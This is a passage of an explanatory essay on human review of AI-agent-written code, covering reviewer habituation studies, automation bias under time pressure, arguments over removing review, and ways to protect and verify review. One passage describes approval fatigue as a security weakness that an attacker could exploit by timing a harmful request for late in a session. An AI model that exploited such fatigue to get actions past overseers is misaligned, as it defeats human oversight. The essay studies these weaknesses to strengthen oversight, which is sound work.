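
The cause matters because hiring more reviewers would help with workload but might do little about habit, while thinner review based on earned trust needs no remedy. The causes can also combine. A reviewer might start skimming because of a long queue, notice no harm, and keep skimming after the queue clears.

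### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers to see whether they changed as they gained experience with AI agents. The data came from public GitHub projects in the first seven months of 2025 and covered 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed agent-written pull requests at least ten times.

| Reviews of agent-written changes | Reviewers' earliest tenth | Reviewers' latest tenth |
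|---|---|---|
| Ended in approval | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews left comments without a verdict. Comparing the two extremes gives the largest difference. When the researchers instead split each reviewer's history in half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

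Yu and colleagues favour habit, driven by a growing workload, as the explanation. Their first reason is that reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general. In January, reviewers in these projects approved human-written changes more often than agent-written ones (37.8% against 30.7%). By June they approved only 29.1% of human-written changes, about ten percentage points below the rate for agent-written ones. The agent-written changes had not become smaller, so easier reviews do not obviously explain their higher approval rate.

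The number of agent-written changes a person had already reviewed also predicted approval better than the date did. If the agents had improved for everyone at once, the date should have mattered more. Among people who had reviewed changes from several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Devin (8.7 to 9.8 points), which suggests that the reviewers had changed rather than one particular agent.

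Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate stayed steady commented about as much as they had. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more changes but still inspect them just as closely.

### Why better code could produce the same figures

The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. The makers of all four main agents updated them during 2025. The comparison with human-written changes can't show whether the code improved, because better agents, too, would raise approval only for agents' work.

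The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers comment on problems, so someone who reads a cleaner change just as closely will still write fewer comments. Approvals also come with fewer comments than requests for changes, so rising approvals and falling comments may largely reflect the same trend and not be separate evidence.

The reviewers' experience is hard to separate from the date, because both increase together and the typical reviewer gave only 17 reviews. Experience could also improve the code itself, because a maintainer who has handled many agent-written changes may have learned which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them.

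Some of the early strictness may also have been a mistake. If reviewers were too suspicious of agents in January, it would be sensible for them to approve more of the agents' work by June even if the code was no better. Strictly, "earned trust" requires the work to improve, but reviewers can also become more trusting because they discover that the work was better than they had assumed.

Yu and colleagues also could not tell how long anyone spent reading. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's history to 13.5 hours in the second. They interpret this as more time in the queue and less time inspecting, which is plausible, but a 13.5-hour wait could include two minutes of reading or two hours. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study that measured reading more directly.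 Developers' eyes rested longer on code labelled as written by a language model, but they did not review it more thoroughly overall.

The growing wait fits the workload explanation, but the other evidence is mixed. If reviewers were only short of time, they should have become more lenient with everyone, but they became stricter with human authors. They may have saved time only where they thought it was safe. The queues never shrank during the study, so it can't show whether reviewers would have become more careful again if they had.

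Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend, with more and more merged agent-written changes getting a human review. The two findings could both be true, because Agarwal and colleagues counted whether a review took place, while Yu and colleagues looked at what people did in their reviews. A project could start reviewing every agent-written change while each review became thinner.

### Trust that grows faster than quality

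Habit is easier to identify when researchers control the quality of the AI's work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

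The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists clearly trusted the system more than was warranted. But they all saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from that early run of correct suggestions.

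In Anthropic's test, professional software testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session. This is closer to a direct observation of habit, though boredom or tiredness could have caused the same decline. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

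Habit would also be a security problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It adds that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately. An attacker who knew that someone approves almost everything after the fiftieth request could hold back a harmful request until then.

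People who use AI every day describe all three causes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Another checked the AI's work closely at first and stopped "once I know it is doing a good job". That could be earned trust or the start of a habit, and the user may not know which.

In the experiment that followed, 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose code was either correct, defective in a way that caused a visible failure, or defective but able to pass its checks. People easily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects and remained confident because they had run general checks, which could not have exposed the problem. Some found evidence of the defect but misread it. Reviewers who approved code after running these general checks would seem careful, even to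 themselves.

### Wrong advice under a time limit

If workload were the main cause, people in a hurry should accept more bad advice from an AI. Researchers have tested this by limiting people's time on AI-assisted tasks.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's estimates, about half of which were highly accurate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

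The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of genetic test requires. In 19 of 280 estimates made with the countdown, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The figures were the same without the countdown. The 280 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate would be higher as a share of only those where it was wrong.

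But the mistakes were larger under time pressure. In those 19 cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The effect may be real, but the errors varied widely, and a gap this size between two groups of 19 could easily be chance.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the same experiment to estimate how much the experts' final answers depended on their own earlier estimate and how much on the AI's. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 for their own estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With it, they were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. A related paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found that time pressure made experts less inclined to favour advice that agreed with them, but again more dependent on the AI overall.

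Relying more on an AI is not necessarily a mistake. The experts' average error was 12.2 points with the AI's help under the countdown, compared with 13.6 points when they worked alone without a time limit.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The participants then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it 17.7% of the time after a two-second look and 14.8% of the time after a ten-second look.

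When the system was wrong, its verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% after a two-second look at a face and by 31% after a ten-second look. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The faces had also disappeared by the time the verdict appeared, so nobody could look again to check it.

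In the largest of the three experiments, Shaw and Nave (summarized in Wharton Executive Education, 2026) gave 485 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers, along with a chatbot secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. Among people who consulted the chatbot, 74.6% followed its wrong advice when they had unlimited time, and 72.3% did so when they had 30 seconds. Some people may have run out of time before they could answer, which would lower the second figure.

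| Experiment | Time limit | Did people accept wrong advice more often? | Were the resulting mistakes larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds or none | No (7% in both) | Apparently, on 19 cases in each group |
| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look | Possibly, but not significantly | Not applicable (a yes-or-no answer) |
| Shaw and Nave | 30 seconds or none | No (72.3% against 74.6%) | Not measured |

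Time pressure still hurt performance in these experiments. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people with access to the chatbot solved 51.9% of the puzzles without a time limit and 38.9% with one. Like the auditors, they reasoned less well in a hurry, but they were not noticeably more likely to follow bad advice. They already followed most of it without a time limit.

More time can make people more receptive to an AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given longer to decide were more likely to switch from their first decision to the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended, if anything, to defer more to the AI when it was wrong.

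Motivation and feedback made a bigger difference. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among those who got neither the payment nor the feedback. Many people who missed errors were therefore capable of catching them. Most code reviewers get no such feedback, or get it months later.

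These tasks are all much shorter than a code review, and a countdown doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a long queue. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed because they have many cases, not because each one is timed. The pathologists could also see the whole image in ten seconds, but a programmer can't read 600 lines in two minutes. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about extreme workloads, but they do suggest that giving reviewers ample time may not be enough to make them catch an AI's mistakes.

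### The case for removing human code review

If people miss many errors even with plenty of time, an organization can reasonably question whether human review is worthwhile, and some firms have concluded that it isn't. Newman and colleagues quote a rule that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

The strongest support for such a rule comes from comparing people with the automatic checks that would replace them. In Anthropic's test, requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have made almost no difference. People can also make a system's results worse. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% with the system's help, but would have scored 92.3% by accepting its every verdict. They overruled correct verdicts and often accepted wrong ones.

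Showing people more of the AI's work doesn't necessarily make their review more careful. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who could read an agent's steps still missed small errors with large consequences. The steps gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to accept a wrong result.

Automatic review is also improving, and unlike human attention, it can grow with the amount of code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of the developers who answered said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. A practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues wrote that "reviewer throughput grows linearly with headcount", whereas AI multiplies what each developer produces. If that is right, any organization that keeps increasing its use of agents will eventually have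 to review less carefully, hire far more reviewers, or stop asking people to read everything.

A review that hardly anyone performs may be worse than none, because other people rely on the approval. If a company knows nobody reads its code, it has a reason to invest in tests, automatic limits and quick ways to undo mistakes, as the OpenAI team with optional review did. It may not do so if it believes its reviewers are reading the code. So far, researchers have not found the feared damage where they have looked, since the share of changes that reversed earlier work stayed flat at the company that doubled its output.

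This is a good argument for code whose faults appear quickly and are easy to fix, but it is less convincing for a payment system or a medical device. The tests of human reviewers also understate what a good reviewer can do. Hua and colleagues tested members of the public judging strangers' faces, and Anthropic's testers were looking after someone else's code. By contrast, Toub caught the agent's mistake in the .NET pattern-matching library because he knew why the old behaviour was there.

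### What an organization could lose

The most common reply is that some defects take a long time to appear. Developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues reported more "little regressions" and "constant patches". One said that AI systems copy a bad pattern because it is already in the code, which spreads the problem without breaking any test. On another team, several interdependent changes were open at once, so nobody could work out what merging one would do.

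These complaints come from a company that still uses human review, so they are not evidence that people would have caught the problems. They are better evidence that problems can build up while reversal rates stay low. The reply will also get weaker if AI reviewers become good at spotting such problems, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't.

When review gets thinner, people also stop understanding their own system. This would matter even if reviewers never caught an error, because somebody may have to take over when the AI fails. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this worry to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work takes away the practice people need when they have to step in.

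One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had built a review agent but was reluctant to let it run by itself every day, because reviewing was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". In the survey, 62% agreed that reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor the author than it used to, and 19% disagreed. Half said it had become less valuable for learning new ways to code. If review has already lost much of its value as training, a team would lose less by removing it, but would then need another way to train junior staff.

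Agarwal and colleagues propose, based on what programmers have written, that people who review only the purpose and architecture of AI-written code lose their grasp of it even when they pay close attention. One programmer wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." Nobody has tested this idea yet. Programmers have long relied on libraries and compilers whose code they never read, so some loss of detailed knowledge is clearly tolerable.

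The last objection is that without a reviewer, the engineer who asked for a change, the manager who removed the review and the company that made the AI could each blame the others. OWASP, a non-profit for software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that makes an operating system, both have guidelines that require human review of every change. According to Newman and colleagues, both organizations cite security and the need for a person to be responsible.

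A reviewer's name on a change does not make anyone answerable in a useful sense if the reviewer never read it. Cigna's doctors, for example, put their names on every denial. Human review can even make it less clear who is responsible, because authors may leave the checking to their reviewers. One interviewee complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". An organization could make the person who requested a change answer for it whether or not anyone else reads it. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who thinks review improves when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

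### Choosing to review less, or drifting into it

StrongDM's rule may be unwise, but somebody decided on it and wrote it down, so colleagues can object to it and nobody who uses the code has to assume that a person read it. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied seem to have changed how they review without any such rule. An approval on GitHub meant the same thing in July as in January, even if the reviewers had read less before giving it.

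The company that doubled its output chose to approve certain changes automatically, and its records show which ones. But the typical reviewer's silent approvals also roughly doubled, and the study does not report that anyone decided this. Managers could look up the automatic approvals and reverse that policy, but they could not tell from the records whether the extra silent approvals came from haste, habit or justified confidence.

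A reviewer can also choose to skip checks without the organization knowing. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed did this and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Either kind of lapse may continue after the workload falls, since the Irish auditors' shortcuts stayed about level while far fewer of them blamed the budget.

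A reviewer who drifts into reading less may end up reading about the right amount by luck. But nobody will have compared the time saved with the errors missed, and nobody will know to reconsider when the AI starts handling riskier work. Sometimes an obvious failure makes a reviewer careful again. One interviewee went back to checking properly after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". A defect that went unnoticed would not have had this effect, and the researchers don't know how long such renewed care lasts.

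## How can an organization protect the time for review?

An organization can limit the items it accepts for review to the number people have time to read properly, and decide openly what happens to the rest. Any choice will have drawbacks, and researchers have tested few of the possible remedies. In accounting, most experiments have tested ways to get auditors to report their hours honestly, while the evidence on preventing shortcuts comes mainly from surveys. In software, the best evidence so far is what reviewers say has helped them.

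### How many items a reviewer can accept

If a reviewer has 600 minutes a week reserved for review and each item needs at least 30 minutes, the reviewer can accept at most 20 items a week. In general, the limit is the reserved minutes divided by the minimum minutes per item.

A team can easily set the limit too high. The minimum time per item has to include rereading it after its author revises it. If rereading takes ten minutes on average, the limit falls from 20 items to 15. Losing two of the ten hours to meetings would alone lower it from 20 to 16. Some items also need less time than others, so a team might set several minimums. The same 600 minutes would cover 15 items at 30 minutes each and another 10 at 15 minutes.

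If 40 items arrive in a week, the organization has four main options:

| Response | What it takes to handle all 40 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay some | 20 items wait | The backlog grows by 20 for every week that 40 arrive |
| Add reviewers | Another 600 protected minutes | Ten hours of somebody's other work |
| Make items smaller or better prepared | A minimum of 15 minutes that still allows a proper review | Authors' time |
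| Let some through without human review | 20 items that are safe enough | The errors in those items that tests and AI reviewers miss |

Delay works well for a temporary rush. If a reviewer can check 20 items a week, and 40 arrive one week and 15 in each week after that, the backlog is gone four weeks after the rush. But if 40 keep arriving each week, 200 items will be waiting after ten weeks, and the newest will wait another ten. Waiting also creates work. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues could produce five pull requests a day, but then had to put far more effort into answering comments, restarting automatic builds and "babysitting the pull requests".

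A second reviewer may not double the limit. Someone new to the code might need 45 minutes per item and get through only 13 of the extra 20, though they should get faster with practice. The organization also has to take other work away from the new reviewer, or the review time won't be protected. If the new reviewer also uses AI agents to write code, the queue may grow.

Letting 20 items through without human review makes sense only if those items are safer than the rest. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each of the 40 items would miss 1.47 errors a week. Reviewing a random 20 for 30 minutes each and skipping the rest would let 2.27 through. The 30-minute minimum would do better only if the skipped items contained no more than about one of the week's four errors. So an organization that can't tell which items are risky could do harm by insisting on a long minimum.

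*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and monitoring the code that people no longer review. The researchers based this advice on one company's experience and did not test it. But monitoring would at least show an organization whether it had chosen the right pull requests to skip.

### Smaller items, and fewer of them

Splitting a large change into pieces doesn't give reviewers more time to read it. Suppose a reviewer spends 5 minutes of a 30-minute review working out what the change is for and 25 checking it. If the author splits the change in half, the reviewer may have to spend those 5 minutes twice, for a total of 35. Splitting can still be worthwhile, because people lose track of long changes and a different reviewer can take one half. But reviewers gain no time if a manager halves the size of each item and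 then doubles the number each of them must finish.

A limit on the size of pull requests would probably affect AI-written code most. At the company that doubled its output, pull requests labeled as AI had a median of 66 changed lines after the goal was announced, compared with 41 for others. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 18% of developers had used or seen a rule that blocked changes above a certain size or complexity.

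An organization could also limit how many changes each person has waiting for review. If ten engineers share the 20 places in the example, each gets two a week. An engineer with nine ideas and an AI agent would have to decide which two were worth a colleague's time. This shifts some of the burden of review to the person who creates the work, who could otherwise avoid it very easily by using agents. Newman and colleagues didn't ask about such a limit, so their survey offers no evidence on whether it works.

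People would get around a limit on size alone by splitting their changes into more pieces, and a limit on number alone by combining several changes into one. A team could avoid both problems by rationing review time instead, with each engineer allowed up to an hour of colleagues' time a week. Someone would then have to estimate how long a change will take to review before anyone has read it. Urgent repairs would also need an exception, and engineers in a hurry might start calling everything urgent.

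A simpler rule is that nobody reviews a change until it is finished, because someone who rereads a change each time it is revised can use up three review slots on it. One interviewee complained of spending time on changes that "will be iterated on 10 times" in response to comments from AI reviewers.

### Which remedies reviewers preferred

Newman and colleagues gave developers a list of 14 remedies that didn't depend on using AI to review. They asked which ones the developers had used or seen, and which two had helped most. About 640 people answered. These are some of the results:

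| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and why | 36% | 26% |
| Write down what people know about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready before asking for review | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
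| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Provide training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Hold discussions about review culture | 22% | 3% |

The last column partly reflects how common each remedy was, since people are unlikely to choose one they have never seen. Dividing the second percentage by the first roughly shows how well each remedy did among people who had seen it. On that basis, stating the author's intent scores 72%, self-review 66% and size limits 61%. Assigning more people or hours still does badly, at 35%. Training scores highest, at 83%, but so few people had seen it that their teams may have been unusual.

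The low score for extra people and hours is surprising if a lack of time is the problem. The organizations that tried adding them may have added too little, or the extra reviewers may not have known the code. On a separate list of ways to manage their own attention, reviewers rated "allocating more time for code review" about as highly as anything else. They may find an extra hour of their own more useful than an extra colleague. The two lists are hard to compare, though, and the scores on the second were too close to rank with confidence.

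The top two remedies also put most of the work on authors, which gave reviewers a reason to like them. That may well be fair. One interviewee thought people should have to review their own code carefully before "asking my time to review the code the robot wrote". But an organization should count authors' time too. If an extra ten minutes of the author's time saves the reviewer only five, the organization has spent more time overall. It might still accept that trade if reviewers are much scarcer than authors.

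Authors can also mark a required self-review as done without doing it, much like premature sign-off in an audit. An engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he asks everyone to run the team's AI review agent before opening a pull request. He then asks the same AI questions himself to check whether they did.

The same manager asks engineers to attach a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it. An AI agent can write the plan too, and may give a convincing reason that the engineer never had. A sentence or two in the engineer's own words would be more useful to a reviewer who needs to know whether anyone wanted the change.

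None of this shows that the preferred remedies catch more errors. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that reports of a remedy being helpful don't show that it works. A remedy can seem helpful because it makes reviewing quicker or less annoying. Self-review might even make a reviewer less careful, since a change with no obvious mistakes looks more trustworthy. To find out, researchers would have to compare the errors that get through with and without each remedy.

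### Does AI review relieve the pressure?

AI review is already common at the company Newman and colleagues studied. Of the 2,590 people in the survey, 82% had used AI to help them review, and most of those used it at least half the time. Asked about its effects, 68% said it had made their reviews faster, and 11% said it had made them slower. Even more than 68% said it had improved the quality of their reviews.

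Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, although one would expect them to have less. The researchers also measured how often people used AI for review, and whether and how often they saw AI-generated comments on the changes they reviewed. None of these measures was associated with less difficulty.

The likelier explanation is that people turn to AI review because they have too much to review, not that AI review slows them down. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realizing that he could be "spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews".

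A tool can help people who still have more trouble keeping up than everyone else. In an invented example, one reviewer has 20 items a week and spends 30 minutes on each without AI, for a total of 10 hours. A colleague has 40 items and uses an AI tool that cuts the time to 20 minutes each, for a total of more than 13 hours. A survey of these two people would link the tool with a heavier burden, even though the colleague would need 20 hours without it.

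The survey can't show how large the benefit is, because respondents answered only once and users and non-users had different workloads. Only 1% had no experience of AI review, so there were also few people to compare users with. A company could learn more by giving a new review tool to some teams before others, in random order.

AI review also adds some work. Among those who answered, 53% said its comments were too long or complicated at least half the time, and 28% said they were difficult or slow to verify that often. In addition, 54% said it missed some important problems at least half the time. Reviewers still have to look for those problems after reading the AI's comments.

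Under the capacity rule, if an AI tool safely cuts the minimum review time per item from 30 minutes to 24, the limit rises from 20 items to 25. That is useful, but far short of 40. If managers respond by expecting 40 anyway, each item gets 15 minutes and the reviewer is worse off than before the tool arrived.

It is also hard to know whether the shorter minimum is safe. In the survey, 46% of respondents said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Reviewers may save some of the time by reading less, and they could sincerely describe that as a faster review. An organization that wants better review could keep the number of items the same at first and see what reviewers do with the time they save.

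### What audit firms have tried

The survey by Otley and Pierce suggests that attainable time budgets would reduce shortcuts, but nobody loosened the budgets to test this. The experiments with time limits are better evidence, though most of them used short tasks.

It also seems sensible to let reviewers help decide how long a review should take. Otley and Pierce found that the audit senior's role in setting a budget influenced whether it was attainable. However, the later Irish survey that measured budgets and deadlines together found no significant link between participation in setting budgets and taking shortcuts. Sweeney and Pierce concluded from interviews with audit seniors that earlier researchers had measured participation inadequately, so they may have missed a real effect. In any case, someone who regularly reviews a payment system probably knows better than a manager who doesn't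 how long a change to it takes to read.

*A Multi-Method Study of the Effects of Eliminating Time Entry* (Hawkins, Newman and colleagues, 2020) examined a pilot at a large regional accounting firm in which auditors worked without time budgets and stopped recording billable hours. Audits in the pilot took as much staff time as would be expected from the firm's other audits. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, which describes a later version of the study, the 21 auditors surveyed felt more independent, less anxious about their evaluations and freer to collect extra evidence.

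This is encouraging for managers who fear that people will waste time without a budget. It is weak evidence of better audits, because the researchers measured time but relied on auditors' opinions about quality. If the auditors really collected more evidence in the same number of hours, they must have saved time somewhere else. Most code reviewers already work without time budgets, and they still face a growing queue.

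Stefaniak and Weber (2018), in *Using Undisclosed Time Budgets to Reduce the Magnitude of Auditors' Underreporting*, tested a less drastic idea, telling auditors that a time budget existed but not how long each task was supposed to take. Auditors who didn't know the figures hid less of their time than those who did. Withholding the figures also seemed to weaken the effect of a tight budget on reporting.

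Stefaniak and Weber explain this as the loss of an anchor, a figure people use as a starting point for their own judgement. An auditor who knows that a task should take four hours and has spent six has an obvious reason to write down four. Without that figure, the auditor tends to assume that six hours was about right. Hiding the budget gave auditors less reason to under-report and made it harder to know how many hours to leave out. It did not change how wrong they thought under-reporting was.

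Researchers have tested two other ways to get honest timesheets. In *Reducing Underreporting by Aggregating Budgeted Time*, Mendoza proposes budgeting a single total instead of a figure for each task. Palamanga Thiombiano and Udeh (2021), in *An examination of a pragmatic approach to minimizing underreporting of time*, gave some of 130 accounting students a policy on how the organization would use the hours they reported, and found that the policy reduced under-reporting.

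These experiments measured reported hours, so they don't show that auditors would check any better. Honest reporting would still help an organization apply the capacity rule, because it can't set a realistic minimum if people hide how long reviews take. A team could ask reviewers to record their time for a few weeks without giving them a target, and promise to use the figures only for planning. Hiding the target permanently is riskier, because reviewers can't object that they have too little time if they don't know how much their manager has allowed.

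Audit firms can also move work out of the busy season by doing some testing in an interim audit, before the client's financial year ends. In the South Korean data that Heo and colleagues analysed, busy-season audits suffered less when auditors did more of the work early. But firms did no more interim work for busy-season audits than for others, even though the rush comes every year.

Heo and colleagues observed this pattern in real audits, where firms had not assigned the early work at random. Well-organized clients may be easier to audit early and also have better accounts. Accounts tested early can also change before the year ends, and the PCAOB has questioned how well auditors extend early results to the final figures. A software team could also move some review earlier by agreeing on a design before an agent writes the code. The reviewer would then have fewer big questions when the pull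 request arrived, but would still need to check that the agent had followed the design.

### Rewarding careful work

Time set aside for review won't last if people's careers depend on something else. Organizations could stop punishing people who go over budget, but the evidence that this would prevent shortcuts is mixed. In *Performance Evaluations in Audit Firms*, Riise Johansen and Christoffersen (2017) found only three earlier studies of the question. Two found no link between shortcuts and how much firms emphasized budgets when evaluating auditors. The third, at a British firm, found more shortcuts where evaluations concentrated on numerical targets.

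Riise Johansen and Christoffersen surveyed 196 auditors in Denmark about how much their superiors valued efficiency, good client relations, and audit quality. Auditors took fewer shortcuts when their evaluations emphasized quality, and more when the evaluations emphasized client relations. An emphasis on efficiency made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that auditors may have coped by moving time from jobs with generous budgets to jobs with tight ones.

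This supports adding quality to evaluations more than removing efficiency from them. The link between client-focused evaluations and shortcuts may also matter for code review, where the person who wrote a change is a little like a client. A company that asks programmers how satisfied they are with their reviewers could end up rewarding the reviewers who approve changes most easily. In Denmark, though, the link was clear only among staff auditors, not managers.

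The survey relied on auditors' accounts of their evaluations and their shortcuts, collected at a single point in time. Firms that emphasize quality may also hire more careful people or train them better. And a written policy may change little if managers quietly prefer people who appear to finish on time, as the managers did in the experiment by Agoglia and colleagues.

Newman and colleagues recommend making people's review work visible to their teams and mentioning it in performance evaluations. This would address one interviewee's complaint that leaders who wanted everything to go faster didn't encourage people to review. It would also give reviewers credit for a week spent on other people's code.

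### Targets, and how people could game them

An organization that sets a target for output can also set targets for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends targets for coverage (the share of changes that people review) and depth (how closely they review them). With both, the company would have seen that people were reviewing a smaller share of changes, and less closely, as its output rose.

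Newman and colleagues also advise using several measures, partly because AI makes simple counts so easy to inflate. But people can game the new measures too. Some of the likely ways are:

| Measure | How someone could improve it without better review |
|---|---|
| Changes merged per engineer | Split one change into several |
| Share of changes that people review | Approve them without reading |
| Share of reviews with a written comment | Leave a trivial comment |
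| Number of reviews per person | Pick the shortest changes |
| Time spent on each review | Leave the page open |
| Number of problems found | Report matters of taste as problems |
| Share of changes later reversed | Repair bad changes with new ones instead of reversing them |

Using several measures together makes some of this easier to notice. If reviewers meet a coverage target by approving everything without reading it, the share of reviews with comments should fall. But a reviewer can ask an AI system to write the comments. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 13% of those asked how they used AI for review said they posted AI-generated comments by hand without editing them. Some comments that appear to be written by people may therefore involve very little human reading.

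An organization could also count a change towards its output target only if the change had received the required review. At the company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests grew to about 3.1 times its earlier level. If the company had counted only those with a written comment from a person, the figure would have been about 1.7 times. This rule would have given engineers a reason to want their changes reviewed, though they might also have asked friendly colleagues for a quick comment.

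Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests keeping the rewards for such measures weak. If a reviewer's bonus depends on the number of comments, the reviewer has a reason to write more of them and read less. A manager can more safely use the number to prompt questions, such as why comments on the payment system have halved since March. For evaluations, it would be better to have an experienced colleague judge the quality of a few of the reviewer's past reviews. The organization would have to protect time for that too.

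## How can an organization or a regulator tell whether review took place?

An organization or regulator can best tell whether review took place by having someone carefully re-examine a random sample of approved items, or by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Both methods take time, and planted errors can damage trust. Activity records take almost no effort to collect, but they are better evidence that a review can't have happened than that it did. The US standard on audit quality control explicitly requires that reviewers have enough time, while European and British laws on automated decisions mostly require a person with the power to overrule the system.

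### What activity records can show

Review software can log when a reviewer opened an item, how long it stayed on the screen, what the reviewer wrote and how often they approved. Some of these records can rule out a proper review. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to read a patient's file. An average of ten minutes wouldn't have proved that they read the files carefully, because they could have left them open while doing something else.

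The most common mistake is to count time spent waiting for a review as time spent reviewing. Yu and colleagues suggest that the longer waits they found on GitHub may have come from longer queues, reviewers giving agents' routine changes a lower priority, or people submitting changes at different times, none of which would mean that anyone read for longer.

To estimate reading time more accurately, a team would have to record when the reviewer was scrolling or opening files. These records would still leave out time spent reading the code in another program, and would include time spent scrolling without thinking.

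Long runs of approvals may also be a warning sign. Yu and colleagues propose flagging them so that a second person can inspect some of the items, but they did not test the idea. Only 5 of their 400 reviewers approved every agent-written change they reviewed, so a rule that flagged only people who never object would identify very few reviewers.

A careful reviewer can also produce a long run of approvals. If 90% of items are sound, a perfect reviewer has a 12% chance of approving the next 20 in a row (0.9^20). If 99% are sound, the chance is 82%. Long runs become normal as the AI improves, so a run is a reasonable basis for choosing items to recheck but poor evidence that the reviewer skipped the checks.

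Yu and colleagues also suggest showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, next to data on defects found later. This seems fairer than sending a manager the approval rate without the defect data. Many people would resent having their scrolling recorded. An organization could reduce the intrusion by reporting results only for whole teams and deleting the detailed logs after a few weeks.

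### Second reviews of a random sample

A second review examines the work itself, so nobody has to watch the reviewer's screen. The organization needs to:

1. Draw items at random from everything reviewers approved in a given period.
2. Give them to someone who took no part in the first review and has enough time to do the job properly.
3. Hide the first reviewer's comments, and if possible the fact that anyone approved the item.
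4. Decide in advance what counts as an error, and let the author or first reviewer dispute the findings.

Random selection matters because people tend to pick items that already look suspicious. Those are good places to find errors, but they make the overall rate look too high. An organization especially worried about its payment system can sample more of the changes to that system, as long as it weights them by their share of all changes when it calculates the overall rate.

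Suppose reviewers approved 4,000 items last quarter. A careful second review of 200 of them finds errors in 6, or 3%. At that rate, the reviewers would have missed errors in about 120 of the 4,000.

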